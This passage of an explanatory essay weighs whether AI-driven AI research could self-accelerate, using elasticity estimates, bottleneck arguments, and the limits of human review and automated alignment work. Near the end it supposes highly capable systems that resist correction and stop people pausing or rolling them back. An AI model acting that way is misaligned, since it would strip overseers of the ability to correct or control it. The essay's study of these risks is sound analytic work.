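He acknowledges that no real system is completely open-loop, and that a language model whose weights never change can still adapt through its memory. He also acknowledges that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. The booksellers' programs come close to this, since neither used its own past prices as an input and the loop existed only between them.

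One commenter replied that industry has run closed-loop AI since the mid-1990s. Most advanced manufacturing plants use *model predictive control*, in which a program forecasts how possible adjustments would affect the process, makes the best one, measures the result and forecasts again. Many of these programs include neural networks. Engineers keep them safe by limiting the rate, direction and size of each change. For instance, a kiln controller might be able to set any temperature below 900 degrees but not change it by more than 2 degrees a minute. The commenter thought any rule about humans in the loop should start from such methods.

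This is a strong objection to a general moratorium, which would cover many ordinary factories and self-driving cars. It is weaker against the narrower ban on AI that improves AI, because nobody knows the safe operating range for a new AI model, whereas an engineer can work out a safe temperature range for a kiln from physics and experience. Another commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it achieves safety by crippling the technology. Worley accepted this description but said governments might still choose to give up some capability for a little more safety.

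Some researchers who build self-modifying models want a similar check, in which a person approves every model that such a system makes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a model edited its own weights and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The experiment was far from a runaway, because every session restarted from the original weights and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

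### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

AI companies already use their models to develop new ones. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, according to the news site Infobae (2026). The company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its staff give the agents. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all the central ideas. Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

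Faster AI research could increase the scale of AI systems' actions while leaving people less time to notice a problem, though it isn't harmful in itself. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this feedback is strong enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if people add no more researchers or computing power. AI could speed up research without meeting this test. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. If that doubling also doubles the speed at which efficiency rises, each further doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.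 If it raises the speed by only 41 per cent, the next doubling takes 41 per cent longer. Progress accelerates by itself only if the speed more than doubles, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

The paper measures each link in the loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, much as the booksellers' loop gain was the product of their two factors, and the threshold is again 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale.

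| Link in the loop | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| More research effort → better algorithms | Efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year | ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 |
| Better algorithms → more capable AI | Index scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power | 6.5 |
| More capable AI → more research effort | Almost none | Unknown |

The unknown value must exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have raised Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

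Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the missing value from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. If the fourfold gain is spread evenly over those 16 points, each point raises productivity by about 9 per cent (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

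Multiplying the three values gives a loop strength of 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, which is below 1. People produce growth in algorithmic efficiency by adding staff and equipment, and feedback of this strength would eventually multiply that growth by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, if the elasticities and the computing power for training stay fixed. The same formula gives the level at which the factory's breakdowns settled, five times the level caused by wear.

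The conclusion also depends on which estimate of how fast algorithms improve is used. The paper lists several, and each gives a different threshold when put into the same formula.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3 times (the value used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below the 9 per cent that the survey implies. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent per point. Other errors would make the feedback look too strong. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. Research spending on AI agents has also grown quickly, so if research inputs now more than triple each year, each increase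 in effort may be producing less progress than the formula assumes. In a July note published by METR (2026), where they work, two of the authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

A later assessment by METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely by itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public, and removed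 the most useful evidence from the published version. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the loop is above its threshold, since feedback below the threshold could also nearly double the pace.

### What could slow the loop down

Even a loop above the threshold could stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it free would reduce the total by only 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, an acceleration that ends when the part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. Researchers might also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, which are easy to test, without improving as quickly at the work most people want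 done.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and cite several experts who think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging ones, meaning the easy improvements. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, doubts that a system would improve abruptly if it had access to its own weights. Pfau argues that it would still have to search for useful changes and work out which ones helped, as ordinary training already does. Wen's (2026) survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found that systems can retain useful changes and, in some limited settings, get better at making them, but that studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

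### Could people check the work of automated researchers?

Even if AI research speeds up, people may still be able to stop a dangerous project, as long as they can follow what the AI systems are doing. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that they can't. Its example is 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, that ratio would reach about a million within four years.

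The speed estimate comes from a hardware test, and real agents spend time waiting for experiments. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the agents would still write 100 times more than the reviewers could read. A better objection is that reviewers don't need to read everything. If one agent run in 100 has a certain fault, a random sample of 300 runs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty run, whether there are ten thousand runs or ten million. Sampling fails when the dangerous event is very rare or reviewers don't recognise it. Lermen expects companies to rely on AI-written summaries instead, which help only if the AI writing them is trustworthy. He also expects reviewers to check less carefully after several rounds without problems.

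Lermen's prediction of rapid growth has weaker support. He assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to current ability, which leads to exponential growth, and he calls his assumptions conservative. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, exponential growth requires a loop strength of exactly 1, but industries from farming to computer chips have historically been well below that without AI's help. Lermen does acknowledge that his model leaves out bottlenecks.

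Another problem would remain even if reviewers had time to read every report. AI companies hope to use AI agents for alignment research, so that each generation helps determine whether the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

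Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a danger in a new model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all miss the danger if it is false. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5 per cent, more than 8,000 times as high. Even if each study's uncertainty were reported honestly, a reader who treated the ten as independent evidence would be far too confident.

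Human researchers share assumptions too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Pfau, a co-author of the paper, argues elsewhere that science recovers from such mistakes because separate groups make different errors and criticise each other. Copies of one AI model share weights and training data, so they may all make the same error. Wentworth's objection to RLHF, that it favours mistakes people overlook, would apply to these copies too.

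Bowkis and colleagues agree with Wentworth that trial and error is unreliable here, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument applies mainly to questions with no clear test, such as how much a result on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers succeeded on safety problems that existing tests could measure, so their success is only weak evidence against the argument. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much more closely AI systems' errors are correlated than people's. They suggest experiments that could help, including one in which one team hides errors in a set of papers and another tries to find them with AI assistance.

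### What can past loops tell us about future ones?

The best reason to doubt that such a loop could cause a catastrophe is that loops usually end before they do unlimited damage. The fly book's price fell when a seller apparently noticed it, a five-second pause helped end the flash crash, and AWS's engineers cleared the backlog of leases by limiting incoming work. Society can also counteract a loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to at least 20 US data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, which could slow AI research even if the technology allowed it to accelerate.

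If people had interrupted 1,000 similar loops without a failure, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such loops were unstoppable. But this reasoning applies only to loops of the same kind. Operators could disconnect the systems in the record, and understood the situation at least as well as the systems did. Lermen is concerned about systems far more capable than people, which might resist correction and prevent people from pausing them or returning to an earlier model. No such system has been tested, and a long record of stopping simpler ones is weak evidence that people could stop a far more capable one.

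The record is also selective, since nobody would be left to study a loop that had killed everyone. But a loop that people couldn't stop would leave plenty of witnesses if it ruined only one company or town. People have failed to stop smaller loops, as the pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft failed to stop MCAS. If unstoppable loops were common at every scale, there should be many small examples.

Christiano gives a reason why medium-sized examples might be missing. If people get good at catching small failures early, the first failure they miss could be very large. A period without serious accidents would then be only weak evidence of safety, because the systems could have dangers that hadn't yet appeared. The weakness of that evidence doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely.

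Records of smaller incidents could be more informative if they included how each loop ended. An operator can note how long the loop ran unnoticed, whether the first attempt to stop it worked, and whether it ended because someone acted or because it stopped on its own. If loops in more capable systems went unnoticed for longer and took more attempts to stop, that would support the fourth premise before any disaster happened.
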